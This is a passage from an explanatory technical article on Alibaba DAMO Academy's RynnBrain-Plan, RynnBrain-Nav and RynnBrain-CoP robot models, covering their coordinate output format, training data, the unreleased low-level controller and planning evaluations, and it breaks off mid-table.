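# RynnBrain-Plan, RynnBrain-Nav and RynnBrain-CoP: how Alibaba's three specialised robot models were trained and how they direct a robot

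## What are the three RynnBrain variants, and what is each one for?

RynnBrain is a family of open vision-language models for robots. DAMO Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, released it in February 2026. Its general-purpose base models answer questions about what a robot's camera shows and can point to places in the picture. DAMO made three variants by giving base models extra training, each for one kind of task. RynnBrain-Plan breaks a household or desk job into steps for a robot arm. RynnBrain-Nav steers a mobile robot along a route described in words. RynnBrain-CoP, short for Chain-of-Point, works out where in a scene a robot should touch something, put something down or move its hand.

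Alibaba means the RynnBrain family to serve as a "brain" for robots, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026). The comparison holds in at least one respect, because all three variants produce text that something else has to turn into movement.

### Vision-language models and two-level robots

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and produces text. RynnBrain has the usual three parts. A vision encoder converts each image into a series of vectors. A small network called the projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the question as a single sequence and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *RynnBrain* (Dang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the February models,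 the team started from Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's general vision-language model, and trained it further on material chosen for robots. In this training, the model learned to write image positions as pairs of whole numbers, so it can include a spot on a table in an answer the same way it includes a word.

A robot arm cannot use such an answer directly, because its motors need a steady stream of target positions. *RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, July 2026), the report on a successor family, describes a control loop that sends commands to the robot every five milliseconds. A model with billions of parameters cannot compose a sentence that quickly, but it doesn't need to, because an instruction such as "pick up the mug" stays correct for several seconds.

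Many robot builders therefore split the work into two levels. The upper level takes the camera images and the task, and outputs what to do next and where. The low-level controller turns that output into joint motion. The upper model may run only once per step of the task, while the controller runs continuously.

The controller can be ordinary motion-planning software or a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements directly. Even a VLA does not produce positions as fast as the motors need them. The one that Li and colleagues built predicts 32 steps of movement at a time, and the 200-per-second loop fills in the positions between them.

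Speed is one reason for the split, and another is that robots have different bodies. In the tests by Li and colleagues, an action consists of 54 numbers for a robot with two arms and two many-jointed hands, and 23 for one with simple grippers and a movable head and torso. A controller for the first robot needs new training to work on the second, but an instruction to take a particular mug by its handle applies to both.

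Dang and colleagues also argue that models trained mainly on recordings of robot actions tend to lose the broad knowledge they gained from ordinary images and text. General vision-language models have that knowledge but a poor understanding of physical space and of how things change over time. A separate upper model can keep the general knowledge and gain the spatial skill without being trained to control the joints of one particular arm. The two levels can also differ in size. RynnBrain-Plan comes with 8 or 30 billion parameters, whereas Dang and colleagues built their controller on the 2-billion-parameter base model to keep its response time short.

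The drawback of this split is that the upper level's message to the lower must contain everything the controller needs. "Pick up the bowl" is enough when there is one bowl on the table, but with three identical bowls the controller can't tell which one is meant. Dang and colleagues ran into this problem when they had Google's Gemini write plans in plain words for a separate VLA to carry out. Where several objects looked alike, the arm often grasped or placed the wrong one. Their remedy is grounding, which ties a word or a step to a particular place in a particular image. All three variants start from base models with this training, and Plan and CoP include the coordinates in their answers.

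A VLA can also take a whole task as its instruction, with no planner above it. Li and colleagues prompt their newer controller this way, for example to pour wine from a bottle into a glass and then place the glass on the table. This works when the controller has been trained on demonstrations of the task. The case for a planner is stronger for long jobs whose steps depend on what is on the table that day, and DAMO made RynnBrain-Plan for this kind of job.

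### Plan, Nav and CoP

Suppose someone asks a robot to clear the table after dinner. RynnBrain-Plan receives the request and a camera image, and outputs one step, such as picking up a bowl. The step includes coordinates for a box around a particular bowl and for an affordance point, the point on an object where the robot should act, perhaps on the rim. After the controller carries out the step, the surrounding software supplies a new image and Plan outputs the next step, such as putting the bowl in a tub, with a few area points marking a free spot inside it. The earlier exchanges stay in the model's input, so it can use the record of finished steps when it generates the next one.

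Plan produces one step at a time, with coordinates for where to carry it out. Planning the whole job in advance would be risky because a dropped fork or a moved plate would make the later coordinates wrong. In one set of tests, Dang and colleagues used a person with a hand-held gripper as the low-level controller, so that a robot arm's errors could not make a good plan fail.

RynnBrain-Nav guides a robot along a route described in words. For example, a visitor might tell a delivery robot to go down the hall, turn left after the sofa and stop beside the fridge. Nav receives this instruction and all the camera images recorded since the start, and outputs a move. Dang and colleagues allow four moves: forward 30 centimetres, left 15 degrees, right 15 degrees, and stop. The robot makes the move, the camera records a new view, and the cycle repeats. A right-angle turn takes six moves in the same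 direction, and crossing a five-metre room takes about seventeen forward moves.

Nav's output is therefore much closer to physical movement than Plan's, with no coordinates or object names. A wheeled base needs only simple software to roll forward a fixed distance or turn a fixed angle, although that software still has to deal with slipping wheels and the cat. The stop command matters as much as the others because the model itself has to end the journey, and a robot that passes the fridge without stopping has not done what the visitor asked.

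RynnBrain-CoP answers questions about location. For example, a user might give it a video filmed while walking through a kitchen and ask where to pull to open the dishwasher. The answer is a point on the handle, but the video may show the dishwasher only briefly and partly hidden by a chair. CoP first writes out its reasoning, and whenever it mentions a relevant object or area, it can attach a box or a set of points in a chosen video frame. It then gives its final answer in one of three forms: affordance points, which mark where to touch something; area points, which mark a region such as an empty stretch of shelf; or a trajectory, a short series of points along which something should move.

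CoP and Plan both output points, so they are easy to confuse. Plan chooses the next step of a longer job based on the steps before it, and its point belongs to that step. CoP answers a single question about location and shows the intermediate places the answer is based on. CoP suits a robot that already has its instructions and only needs to find the right spot in a cluttered room. The base models can also answer such questions, but without the written reasoning. DAMO's model pages call models like CoP "Thinking" variants, the label Alibaba also uses for versions of Qwen3-VL that reason before they answer.

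### The February release and the missing controller

The project's GitHub repository dates the code and the checkpoints, the files that hold the trained weights, to 9 February 2026. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain* (2026), the Nav checkpoint's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, instead gives 2 February for the release of the weights. Alibaba launched the models publicly on 10 February, according to Caixin. The repository lists the technical report under 15 February, but the report itself is dated 17 February.

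Alibaba released seven RynnBrain checkpoints. Three are base models: RynnBrain-2B, RynnBrain-8B and RynnBrain-30B-A3B. The other four are variants: RynnBrain-Plan-8B, RynnBrain-Plan-30B-A3B, RynnBrain-Nav-8B and RynnBrain-CoP-8B. The number before the B is the approximate number of parameters in billions. The 30B-A3B models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, in this case about 3 billion of 30 billion. This saves computation but not memory, since all 30 billion must be loaded. Hugging Face lists the Nav checkpoint at 9 billion parameters of two bytes each, so its weights alone take up about 18 gigabytes. At the same precision, the weights of Plan-30B-A3B take up about 60 gigabytes.

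DAMO later added a fourth base model, which has no variants of its own. Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain-4B* lists it with the original seven models. Some models in the technical report are not available to download. Dang and colleagues also trained navigation models from the 2B and 30B-A3B bases to compare sizes, but the list includes Nav only at 8B.

The licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the models, including in commercial products, as long as they pass on the licence and keep its notices. A company can build Plan into a robot it sells, or train Nav further on data from its own warehouse, without asking Alibaba.

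The technical report also describes a fourth variant, RynnBrain-VLA, the low-level controller that Dang and colleagues made to go with Plan. It takes a located step in Plan's output format and outputs robot arm movements. Dang and colleagues write that all model checkpoints are public, but the February list has no entry for RynnBrain-VLA. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveiled Open Sourced Embodied Foundation Model for Robotics* also names only three specialised models.

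The later list that includes the 4B model also has no VLA. DAMO released RynnBrain 1.1 in July 2026, and the list in Alibaba DAMO Academy's *RynnBrain1.1-9B* contains three new base models, with 2, 9 and 122 billion parameters, and no specialised variants. Li and colleagues describe a new RynnBrain-VLA and test it on three kinds of robot, but they say they "release" the base models and say only that they "develop" the VLA. As of those July documents, DAMO had not listed weights for either version of RynnBrain-VLA for download.

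Someone who downloads Plan therefore gets only half of the system. The checkpoint outputs a sentence containing a box and a point, but it can't move an arm. The user has to supply a controller that turns these image coordinates into a grasp at a real position in the room. One option is to train a VLA from the public 2B base model using the method in the technical report, which requires recordings of a person operating the arm by remote control. Another is to adapt an existing VLA to Plan's format. Dang and colleagues did this with π0.5, a general-purpose VLA, to compare it with their own controller, RynnBrain-VLA. π0.5 picked up the requested object in 47 per cent of attempts, against 77 per cent for RynnBrain-VLA. A third option is to use conventional grasping software with a depth camera.

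The gap also limits what outsiders can check. A laboratory with similar objects can repeat the planning tests in which a person carried out the steps, but it cannot use the same controller to repeat the demonstrations in which Plan and RynnBrain-VLA ran a robot together.

Even with published weights, the owner of any robot other than a Franka arm would have had to collect new recordings, because Dang and colleagues trained the February controller only on that type of arm, using six pick-and-place tasks with three objects. The lack of published weights matters little to users of Nav and CoP, because Nav's four moves need no learned controller and a robot's existing grasping software can use a point or path from CoP.

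The table sets out the three variants that anyone can download.

| Variant | Parent model | Input | Output | Sizes released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain-Plan | RynnBrain-8B or RynnBrain-30B-A3B | A task in words, camera images, and the exchanges from earlier steps | The next step in words, with a box, area points or an affordance point | 8B and 30B-A3B |
| RynnBrain-Nav | RynnBrain-8B | A route in words and the camera images since the start | One move: forward, left, right or stop | 8B |
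| RynnBrain-CoP | RynnBrain-8B | A question or instruction about a place, with images or video | Written reasoning with boxes and points, then a final set of points or a path | 8B |

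## What could the base model do before it was specialised?

The base model could already mark places in an image and had been trained a little on planning, but its training data contained no navigation moves. These abilities and gaps largely determined what DAMO had to add to make each variant.

### What came from Qwen3-VL

Dang and colleagues started from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen3-VL, which answer directly instead of writing out their reasoning first. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists four stages of earlier training, totalling about 2.2 trillion tokens. Some of that material already concerned physical action, including labels such as "graspable" and "pressable" for objects, and questions about what to move first to reach a book behind a monitor. So RynnBrain's training extended skills that Qwen3-VL partly had.

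The design also came from Qwen3-VL. Its projector merges each two-by-two block of image features into a single token, so the language model has a quarter as many inputs to process. A technique called DeepStack adds features from three depths of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, which gives the language model fine detail as well as the encoder's final, more abstract description of the picture. Each visual token carries a position in time, height and width. Dang and colleagues kept this design and changed the training data and the form of the answers.

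RynnBrain treats both images and videos as sequences of frames. A photograph is a single frame, and a video is sampled at even intervals. In their tests, Dang and colleagues took two frames per second, up to a limit of 512 frames. In videos longer than four minutes and sixteen seconds, the frames are further apart to stay within that limit. In a ten-minute tour of a house, the model gets a frame about every 1.2 seconds, so it could miss something that the camera passes quickly.

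### Places written as numbers

A position in a frame consists of two whole numbers from 0 to 1000. The first is the distance from the left edge in thousandths of the frame's width, and the second is the distance from the top in thousandths of its height. Qwen3-VL already used this scale. The Qwen team adopted it so that the model would better handle images of different sizes and shapes and other software could use the answers more easily.

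RynnBrain learns these numbers in the same way as words. In training, it receives the frames and a question, and its weights change to make each token of the example answer more probable, given the tokens before it. The training minimises this quantity:

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, V)

Here V stands for the frames, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example answer, including its coordinates. Dang and colleagues describe predicting a coordinate as a classification problem in which each whole number is a separate class. The formula has no term for the distance between the predicted coordinate and the example, so if the example coordinate is 630, an answer of 631 is as wrong as 200. The reinforcement learning that later produced CoP does account for distance for affordance points and trajectories.

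Dang and colleagues averaged this loss within each sample before averaging across samples, so an answer consisting of a single point counts as much as a paragraph describing a video. They did this to reduce communication between processors, but it also suits a model whose most useful answers may contain only a few numbers.

### Tags and key frames

RynnBrain's answers put coordinates between tags that name the type of place, together with the number of the video frame they refer to, called the key frame. The coordinates alone wouldn't show whether they mark a handle or a free spot on a shelf, or which frame they belong to. The examples below come from Dang and colleagues, with the punctuation made uniform.

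| Output | What the coordinates mark | Key frame | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object box | Two opposite corners of a rectangle around an object | The frame that shows the object most clearly | `<object> <frame 1>: (805, 95), (1000, 560) </object>` |
| Area points | One or more points inside a region | A frame that shows the region | `<area> <frame 1>: (890, 371), (890, 370) </area>` |
| Affordance point | One place to act on an object | The frame most relevant to the action | `<affordance> <frame 2>: (630, 602) </affordance>` |
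| Trajectory | Up to ten points, in order | The frame that shows the start of the path | `<trajectory> <frame 2>: (714, 800), (721, 775), (735, 725), (999, 540) </trajectory>` |

The bounding box marks the answer to a question about what to pick up from a chair for warmth. The area points mark free space on a toilet lid, the affordance point shows where to push a nightstand drawer, and the trajectory shows the path for moving a blue box from a bed to a drawer.

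The model generates its answer from left to right, with the frame number before the coordinates, so it selects a frame first and then a point within it. If the camera has moved, correct coordinates are useless with the wrong frame number, so the receiving software must also store the frames to look up the right one.

For a single image, the model leaves out the frame number. Alibaba DAMO Academy kept this shorter form in RynnBrain 1.1. In one sample prompt for that version, the model has to put a box around an appliance that heats food quickly. The prompt doesn't name the appliance, so the model has to work out which object fits. It specifies the tags and the range of the numbers, as do the training prompts for boxes, points and trajectories.

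A question can also contain tagged coordinates. In one example, the user gives a bounding box in frame 0 and asks what the object inside it is made of, and the model answers that it is leather. A person or a program can ask about one of three identical bowls in the same way.

To use an answer, software converts it to pixels. Take the drawer point, (630, 602), in an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high:

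- Horizontal position: 630 ÷ 1000 × 640 = 403.2
- Vertical position: 602 ÷ 1000 × 480 = 288.96

The point is therefore at about pixel (403, 289). *GenSeg-R1* (2026), a project that trains Qwen3-VL to pick out objects from descriptions, uses the same linear rule in reverse to convert pixel positions in its training images to the range from 0 to 1000. One such image is 840 by 840 pixels.

The horizontal and vertical coordinates have different scales unless the image is square. In the 640-by-480 image, 100 units cover 64 pixels horizontally but 48 vertically. Software that needs the length or angle of a path should therefore convert the points to pixels first. Pixel positions don't include depth, so the robot still needs to find out how far away the drawer is.

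### What the training data contained

The pretraining mixture has 19.89 million samples. Dang and colleagues call this stage pretraining because it comes before the variants are trained, although Qwen3-VL had already been pretrained.

| Material | Samples (millions) |
|---|---|
| General images, video and text | 4.80 |
| Tasks filmed from a first-person view | 2.77 |
| Distances, sizes and spatial relations | 2.50 |
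| Properties of objects | 1.10 |
| Text visible in a scene | 1.00 |
| Counting | 0.30 |
| Localisation: boxes, areas, affordance points, trajectories and grasps | About 7 |
| Manipulation planning | 0.16 |
| Total | 19.89 |

The general material makes up about a quarter of the mixture and helps the model keep Qwen3-VL's broad abilities. Most of the rest teaches it about physical scenes. To write many of the spatial questions, Dang and colleagues needed exact measurements of rooms they had only on video. They used software to reconstruct each scene in 3D and located the floor to establish which way was up. They then calculated distances and heights from the reconstruction and inserted them into question templates, which produced about 1.1 million questions with answers. The model received only the images or video, so it had to learn to estimate the measurements from those.

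Localisation takes up roughly a third of the mixture, but most of that data is still images. The affordance-point data has about 736,000 samples from still images and 6,000 from video, and the trajectory data has about 520,000 from still images and 6,000 from video. The area data has more video, with about 228,000 samples. The base model therefore had much more practice at finding a place in a given image than at choosing the right frame from a video. CoP's later training addressed this weakness by including cases in which the model had picked the wrong frame.

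The localisation data also includes 1.3 million grasping samples, whose answers give the four corners of a tilted rectangle representing the gripper. Plan and CoP don't use this format. On Cornell-Grasp, a public grasping test, RynnBrain-8B scored 26.6 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 21.2.

Li and colleagues later replaced the rectangle with a contact point and an angle. They argue that an object usually allows many good grasps, and that the rectangle's size depends on the gripper and each dataset's conventions. A test that compares an answer with one reference rectangle can therefore mark a usable grasp as wrong. This may partly explain the low scores, but Dang and colleagues did not test the predicted grasps on a robot.

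### A small amount of planning

Manipulation planning accounts for 0.8 per cent of the samples. Dang and colleagues made these samples from recordings in two public collections of robot data, AgibotWorld Alpha and Open X-Embodiment. They used an in-house model to split long tasks into short actions in the order they happened, and people checked the result. The team then marked the objects involved with boxes, the areas where things should go with points, and the places to act with affordance points.

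Each finished sample contains the frames leading up to a step, the instruction for the whole task, and the next subtask with its coordinates. For example, the instruction might be to open a fridge and get a drink. Once the fridge is open, the correct answer is to pick up the drink with the left arm at (870, 390), near the top of a bounding box from (851, 358) to (890, 601). The model has to choose the action, the object and where to hold it, and state all three in one sentence.

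Each of these samples contains one question and one answer. The frames may show what happened earlier, but the input has no record of the steps the model has already given. This matters little for a short task, but when a robot is clearing a table, the model may not be able to tell whether a cup in the sink was there from the start or the robot just put it there. RynnBrain-Plan has a record of its earlier steps. Its extra training could concentrate on using that record because the base model already had the planning format and some of the skill.

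CoP's training mainly added the written reasoning, since the base model could already produce all three forms of final answer.

Nav had to learn a new set of outputs because the pretraining mixture has no navigation category. Dang and colleagues list a navigation prompt among their training prompts, but they trained Nav afterwards on separate data from a simulator. The base model's practice with distances, directions and camera rotation was relevant to navigation, and RynnBrain proved a better starting point for Nav than Qwen3-VL did.

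### Gains and losses against Qwen3-VL

The table compares the RynnBrain base models with the Qwen3-VL models they came from on four public tests, to show what the additional training changed. VSI-Bench has questions about the layout and contents of places filmed on video. In RefSpatial-Bench, the model has to point to places described by their relation to other things. RealWorldQA has questions about photographs of everyday scenes, and ChartQA has questions about charts. Each cell gives the Qwen3-VL score first, then the RynnBrain score.

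| Test | 2B | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 53.9 → 70.5 | 60.3 → 71.0 | 65.8 → 74.5 |
| RefSpatial-Bench | 30.3 → 52.7 | 53.4 → 59.2 | 53.1 → 59.2 |
| RealWorldQA | 63.9 → 60.4 | 71.5 → 67.3 | 73.7 → 69.7 |
| ChartQA | 79.1 → 78.2 | 89.6 → 86.5 | 83.7 → 88.3 |

The 2B Qwen3-VL scores come from the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, and the rest come from Dang and colleagues. Their 8B comparison looks fair to Qwen3-VL, since the Qwen team reports the same scores for that model on RealWorldQA and ChartQA, and scores within a point of theirs on the other two tests.

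The smallest model gained the most. On RefSpatial-Bench, RynnBrain-2B came within a point of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about four times as many parameters.

Some of these gains probably come from training on similar questions. The training data includes RefSpatial, a dataset from the same paper as RefSpatial-Bench, and VSI-590K, a spatial dataset by a team that includes two of the creators of VSI-Bench. The model did improve, but these two tests can't show how much it improved on unfamiliar kinds of spatial question.

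Training on similar questions did not always improve scores. Dang and colleagues also trained on QAEgo4D, a set of questions about first-person videos, yet RynnBrain-8B scored 43.9 on its test and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 44.0. On EgoTextVQA's indoor questions, about text in first-person video, accuracy fell from 38.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B to 31.6 for RynnBrain-8B, even though the training data included a million samples about text in scenes.

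Dang and colleagues say that RynnBrain maintains Qwen3-VL's general visual understanding. At 8B, this holds for six of their eight general tests, where the two models score within a point of each other. RynnBrain scored lower on the other two, ChartQA and RealWorldQA. At 30B-A3B it scored higher than Qwen3-VL on ChartQA, but its RealWorldQA score was about four points lower at every size. The RealWorldQA loss matters more for a robot, which will see everyday scenes far more often than charts.

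Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with RynnBrain 1.1, which starts from the newer Qwen3.5. Their smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, outscored the largest Qwen3.5 model they tested, with 122 billion, in localisation. They conclude that training on coordinates improves localisation more than increasing model size does. Most of their localisation tests are DAMO's own, which favours models trained on DAMO's answer format. But RynnBrain 1.1-2B also outscored Qwen3.5-9B on the public RefSpatial-Bench, by 58.5 to 37.3.

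## How was RynnBrain-Plan trained to plan long manipulation tasks?

DAMO fine-tuned the base model on a few hundred recorded tasks, each written as a dialogue in which camera images alternate with steps. The base model could already name a step and mark where to carry it out. It learned from the dialogues to take the earlier steps into account when choosing the next one.

### Dialogues as memory

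Suppose a robot is tidying a desk by putting thin pens in a holder and thick pens in a row on the desk. Its gripper is holding a pen, but the camera shows only the tip, so the image may not show which kind it is. The previous step, "pick up the thin pen", identifies it if the model still has access to that step.

Earlier steps can also determine details the instruction leaves open. In one version of DAMO's fruit-sorting task, the robot has to arrange each type of fruit in a row on either side of a mug, but the instruction doesn't say which fruit goes on which side. Once the robot has put the first apple on the left, the other apples should go there too. The image alone may not show which fruit the robot has already placed.

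Dang and colleagues gave the model this record by changing the form of the training examples. In pretraining, a planning example had one question and one answer. With Q for the instruction, V for the images and M for the step with its coordinates, the model learned to estimate:

P(M | Q, V)

The examples for Plan have many turns. At turn k, the model has the instruction, the images from every turn so far and all the steps it has already given:

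P(Mₖ | Q, V₁, M₁, V₂, M₂, …, Vₖ₋₁, Mₖ₋₁, Vₖ)

This requires no change to the model's architecture, because the earlier images and steps are part of the input and the model processes them in the same way as the latest image. The "memory" lasts for one task and disappears when the software starts a new dialogue.

The input grows with every turn. Qwen3-VL's vision encoder produces one token for each square of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 640 by 480 pixels takes up 300 tokens. Dang and colleagues don't give a maximum input length for Plan, but they set 16,384 tokens for Nav and CoP. If each turn added one such image and a step of 80 tokens, Plan could fit about 40 turns into that length, enough to pick up and put down 20 objects. A second camera would cut the number of turns almost in half.

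Dang and colleagues put coordinates only on the last frame of each turn, which tied each new step to the current scene. In the pretraining data, they had marked randomly chosen frames. That works for teaching a model to find objects in a video, but it doesn't suit a robot that is about to act, because an object may have moved since an earlier frame. Coordinates from earlier turns stay in the dialogue as a record of where objects used to be.

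This kind of memory has a weakness, because it records the steps the model gave whether or not they worked. If the pen slips out of the gripper, the dialogue still contains "pick up the thin pen", and only the new image shows the pen back on the desk. The model then has to repeat the step instead of moving on to the pen holder. Dang and colleagues describe their training recordings as expert demonstrations but don't say whether any include a slip and a second attempt.

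In training, the earlier steps in Plan's input come from the expert's recording and are presumably correct, but in use the model produces them itself, so a mistake at turn 3 is still in the input at turn 10. Dang and colleagues reduced a similar problem in Nav by collecting new training data while the model was steering, but they describe no such stage for Plan.

### The planning prompt and a sample run

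The planning prompt that Dang and colleagues print tells the model that it is a "dual-arm robot planning the next action" and states the goal. It then sets three rules for the answer:

- The answer is a single, complete sentence.
- The sentence includes a frame number and whole-number coordinates from 0 to 1000.
- Each set of coordinates stands between tags, with one point for an affordance or an area and two opposite corners for an object.

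Plan marks an area with only one point, which is enough to show where to put down a pen. The base model can use several points when it answers a question about location. The rules still require a frame number, but in Plan's training examples the right frame is always the last one of the turn.

The goal in the printed prompt is to tidy a desk. The robot has to put the thin pens in a pen holder, arrange the thick pens from left to right in the order red, black and blue, and leave no rubbish on the desk. The run below is an illustration with invented coordinates, and it assumes one image per turn, numbered from 0 across the whole dialogue.

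The desk has two thin pens, three thick pens and a ball of paper on it, with a pen holder at the back and a bin at the right-hand edge. The software sends the prompt and the first image, frame 0. The model answers with one sentence:

`Pick up the thin pen <object> <frame 0>: (300, 610), (470, 640) </object> at <affordance> <frame 0>: (385, 625) </affordance>.`

The affordance point is near the middle of the pen. After the low-level controller carries out the step, the software adds a new image, frame 1, in which the gripper is holding the pen above the desk. The input now contains the prompt, frame 0, the first step and frame 1. The model answers:

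`Put the thin pen in the pen holder at <area> <frame 1>: (125, 150) </area>.`

The run continues in the same way, with two steps for each object.

| Steps | Object | Where to pick it up | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | First thin pen | (385, 625) | Pen holder, (125, 150) |
| 3 and 4 | Second thin pen | (610, 438) | Pen holder, (125, 150) |
| 5 and 6 | Thick red pen | (705, 722) | Left end of a clear strip, (300, 850) |
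| 7 and 8 | Thick black pen | (335, 472) | Right of the red pen, (500, 850) |
| 9 and 10 | Thick blue pen | (855, 322) | Right of the black pen, (700, 850) |
| 11 and 12 | Ball of paper | (875, 650) | Bin, (950, 930) |

Where the black pen should go in step 8 depends on where the red pen ended up. If the controller had put the red pen down at 340 instead of 300, the image for step 8 would show this, and the model could shift the black pen's target position to the right by the same amount.

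Some of the steps could be done in a different order. The robot could throw away the paper first, or start with the blue pen and leave space for the other two. Training on demonstrations teaches the model to reproduce the expert's order, even where another would work as well.

The three rules require every answer to contain coordinates, even when there is nothing left to pick up, so there is no way to report that the desk is tidy. Anyone who uses the printed prompt unchanged needs another way to end the run, such as a person watching or a separate check of the final image.

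### Atomic actions

Each step in the run is an atomic action, the smallest unit of a plan. Dang and colleagues took the idea from *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), which describes a two-level robot system from Physical Intelligence, Stanford and Berkeley. Its upper model turns a request such as "Could you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" into short commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A VLA called π0 converts each command into movement.

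To train the system, Shi and colleagues recorded people operating robots by remote control and cut the recordings into short skills, most of them one to three seconds long. Each skill got a label. The upper model learned to produce these labels as commands, and the VLA learned to carry them out.

A command of this size suits both the planner and the VLA. "Make a sandwich" would leave too many decisions to the VLA, while "move two centimetres to the left" would require the slow planner to run many times a second. Short actions such as picking up and putting down also recur across tasks, from sorting fruit to setting a table, so once the planner has learned them, it mostly has to learn which object comes next.

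Shi and colleagues tested their VLA on such commands by having an expert type them in place of the upper model. The VLA carried out the tasks almost without error, so they concluded that most failures came from choosing the wrong command rather than from the movement. Dang and colleagues later did the opposite, using a model as the planner and a person as the controller.

General knowledge alone was not enough to choose the right commands. Shi and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as the upper model, with the same VLA and a list of the most common commands to choose from. It still lost track once the robot started moving. It sometimes told the robot to pick up a new object while the gripper was full, and once produced "pick up bermuda triangle". Their own, much smaller model had an instruction accuracy more than 40 per cent higher on average. Instruction accuracy was the share of commands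 that a human evaluator, who didn't know which system was running, judged to fit both the request and the scene.

That smaller model had no record of its earlier commands. It received only the current images and the user's request, and the system ran it again every second or whenever the user spoke. So a planner can clear a table without the kind of memory that Plan has, at least when the current images show what is left to clear. The record matters more when the image leaves something out, as with the half-hidden pen. Dang and colleagues tested the record's value directly by training a version of Plan on single-turn examples, which did far worse on their tasks.

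The two teams also differ in where their instructions came from. Shi and colleagues expected that recordings with short labels would not teach a model to follow complicated requests, so they gave a vision-language model the images and label for each skill and had it write a request the user might have made beforehand. For "pick up the lettuce", it might write "Can you add some lettuce for me?" Without training on these invented requests, the upper model chose commands that fitted the scene but ignored the user's restrictions, for example by adding pickles the user had ruled out.

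Li and colleagues later worked backwards in a similar way for RynnBrain 1.1, when they added a robot dataset called Galaxea-G0 to the base model's planning data. Its recordings had labels for the individual steps but no overall instruction, so they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write one from the sequence of steps. They then converted the recordings to the format with coordinates that the first RynnBrain used. Dang and colleagues do not describe inventing requests for Plan's own dialogues, so Plan's ability to follow unusual instructions must come mainly from the base model.

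### Steps in words and steps with coordinates

In Hi Robot, the upper model passes only words to the VLA. Dang and colleagues kept the short actions and added coordinates, which matter most when several objects look the same.

With three identical white bowls on a table, the planner could try a more exact instruction, such as "pick up the empty white bowl to the left of the jug". The controller would then have to work out which bowl is empty and which side of the jug is meant, and reach the same answer as the planner. If the planner instead marks one bowl with a box, the controller only has to find the object inside it.

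The same applies to putting things down. "Place the black pen next to the red pen" doesn't specify which side or how far away. An area point gives one spot on the desk, to within the accuracy of the planner's coordinates.

Coordinates also have drawbacks. They become wrong if someone moves the bowl before the gripper arrives, whereas the description "the white bowl" still applies. They are useless to a controller that has not learned to read them or doesn't have the image they refer to. If the planner marks the wrong bowl, the coordinates lead the controller to it, but a controller given only words might still pick the right one. Plan's sentences contain both words and coordinates, so a controller could in principle compare the two, although Dang and colleagues describe no such check.

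The logical case for coordinates is stronger than the direct evidence from complete robot runs, which is thin. That evidence comes from the comparison with Gemini's plans in words for π0.5, but the two systems also had different planners and controllers. Dang and colleagues give no numbers for the comparison. Running Plan and RynnBrain-VLA both with and without the coordinates would have isolated their effect.

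### The size of the dataset and the missing settings

Dang and colleagues describe Plan's training data as a "tiny in-house dataset" and say that a few hundred samples were enough. This agrees with their account of the experiments, for which they collected 100 expert demonstrations of each of three tasks:

- **Object Classification:** sorting fruit into rows by type.
- **Desk Organization:** putting away pens and throwing out rubbish.
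- **Distribute Tableware:** setting out tableware for a given number of people.

The two figures match if each demonstration became one dialogue, giving 300 samples. If every demonstration had 12 steps, as in the run above, the model would have learned from 3,600 steps with coordinates. The dataset is still very small compared with the 160,000 planning samples from pretraining.

So little data could be enough because the model mainly had to learn to use a growing record, and each dialogue gave it practice at this on every turn after the first. But all 300 demonstrations come from three tabletop tasks, so they don't cover other kinds of work, such as folding clothes or cooking.

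The technical report leaves out much of what another team would need to repeat the training. Dang and colleagues don't state Plan's learning rate, batch size or number of epochs (passes through the training data). They also don't say how many images each turn contains, how long the demonstrations are or how they were recorded. Their list of public releases includes code, checkpoints and benchmarks but not this dataset.

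The settings for the other variants can't be assumed to apply to Plan. Dang and colleagues trained Nav for one epoch with a batch size of 256, and the supervised stage of CoP for one epoch with a batch size of 128. With 300 samples, a batch size of 128 would allow only three weight updates per epoch, so Plan probably needed smaller batches, more epochs or both. Too few updates could leave the model unable to use the record, while too many could make it memorise the 300 demonstrations.

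Documentation for the successor models doesn't supply the missing details. Alibaba DAMO Academy's page for RynnBrain 1.1-9B lists planning among the skills its example notebooks cover, but none of the eight notebooks listed there is about planning. For training, the page points to RynnScale, a codebase it describes as a guide to pretraining and evaluation. A team that wants to teach Plan a new task can copy the dialogue format from the technical report, but it will have to record its own demonstrations and find suitable training settings by experiment.

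## How well does RynnBrain-Plan plan?

In DAMO's own test, both sizes of RynnBrain-Plan completed most of the work, even on a task absent from the fine-tuning data. Versions trained without the record of earlier steps achieved little beyond the easiest level. The test is small, though. *DIRECT* (Dao, Ganai and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8B model on a different benchmark, where it planned about as well as a general model half its size.

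### A person in place of the robot arm

To judge the plan alone, Dang and colleagues had a person carry out each step with a Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a handheld gripper for recording demonstrations without a robot.

This rules out failed grasps, but it also makes the coordinates matter less. If Plan's point lands two centimetres to the side of a pen, a person will still pick up the pen, but a robot arm may miss it. The test therefore mainly measures whether Plan chooses the right objects, destinations and order. Dang and colleagues don't say what the person did when the words and the coordinates of a step disagreed.

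The score is Task Progress, the percentage of subtasks completed by the end of an attempt. Each model attempted each task five times at each of three difficulty levels, and the published scores average those five attempts. Trained annotators scored the attempts. Dang and colleagues took the measure from the Hi Robot experiments, in which Shi and colleagues hid from the annotators which model was running. Dang and colleagues don't mention doing the same.

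### The four tasks

The table summarises the instructions in the technical report's appendix. For Table Bussing, which means clearing a table, the instruction is always "Bus the table" and only the objects change.

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
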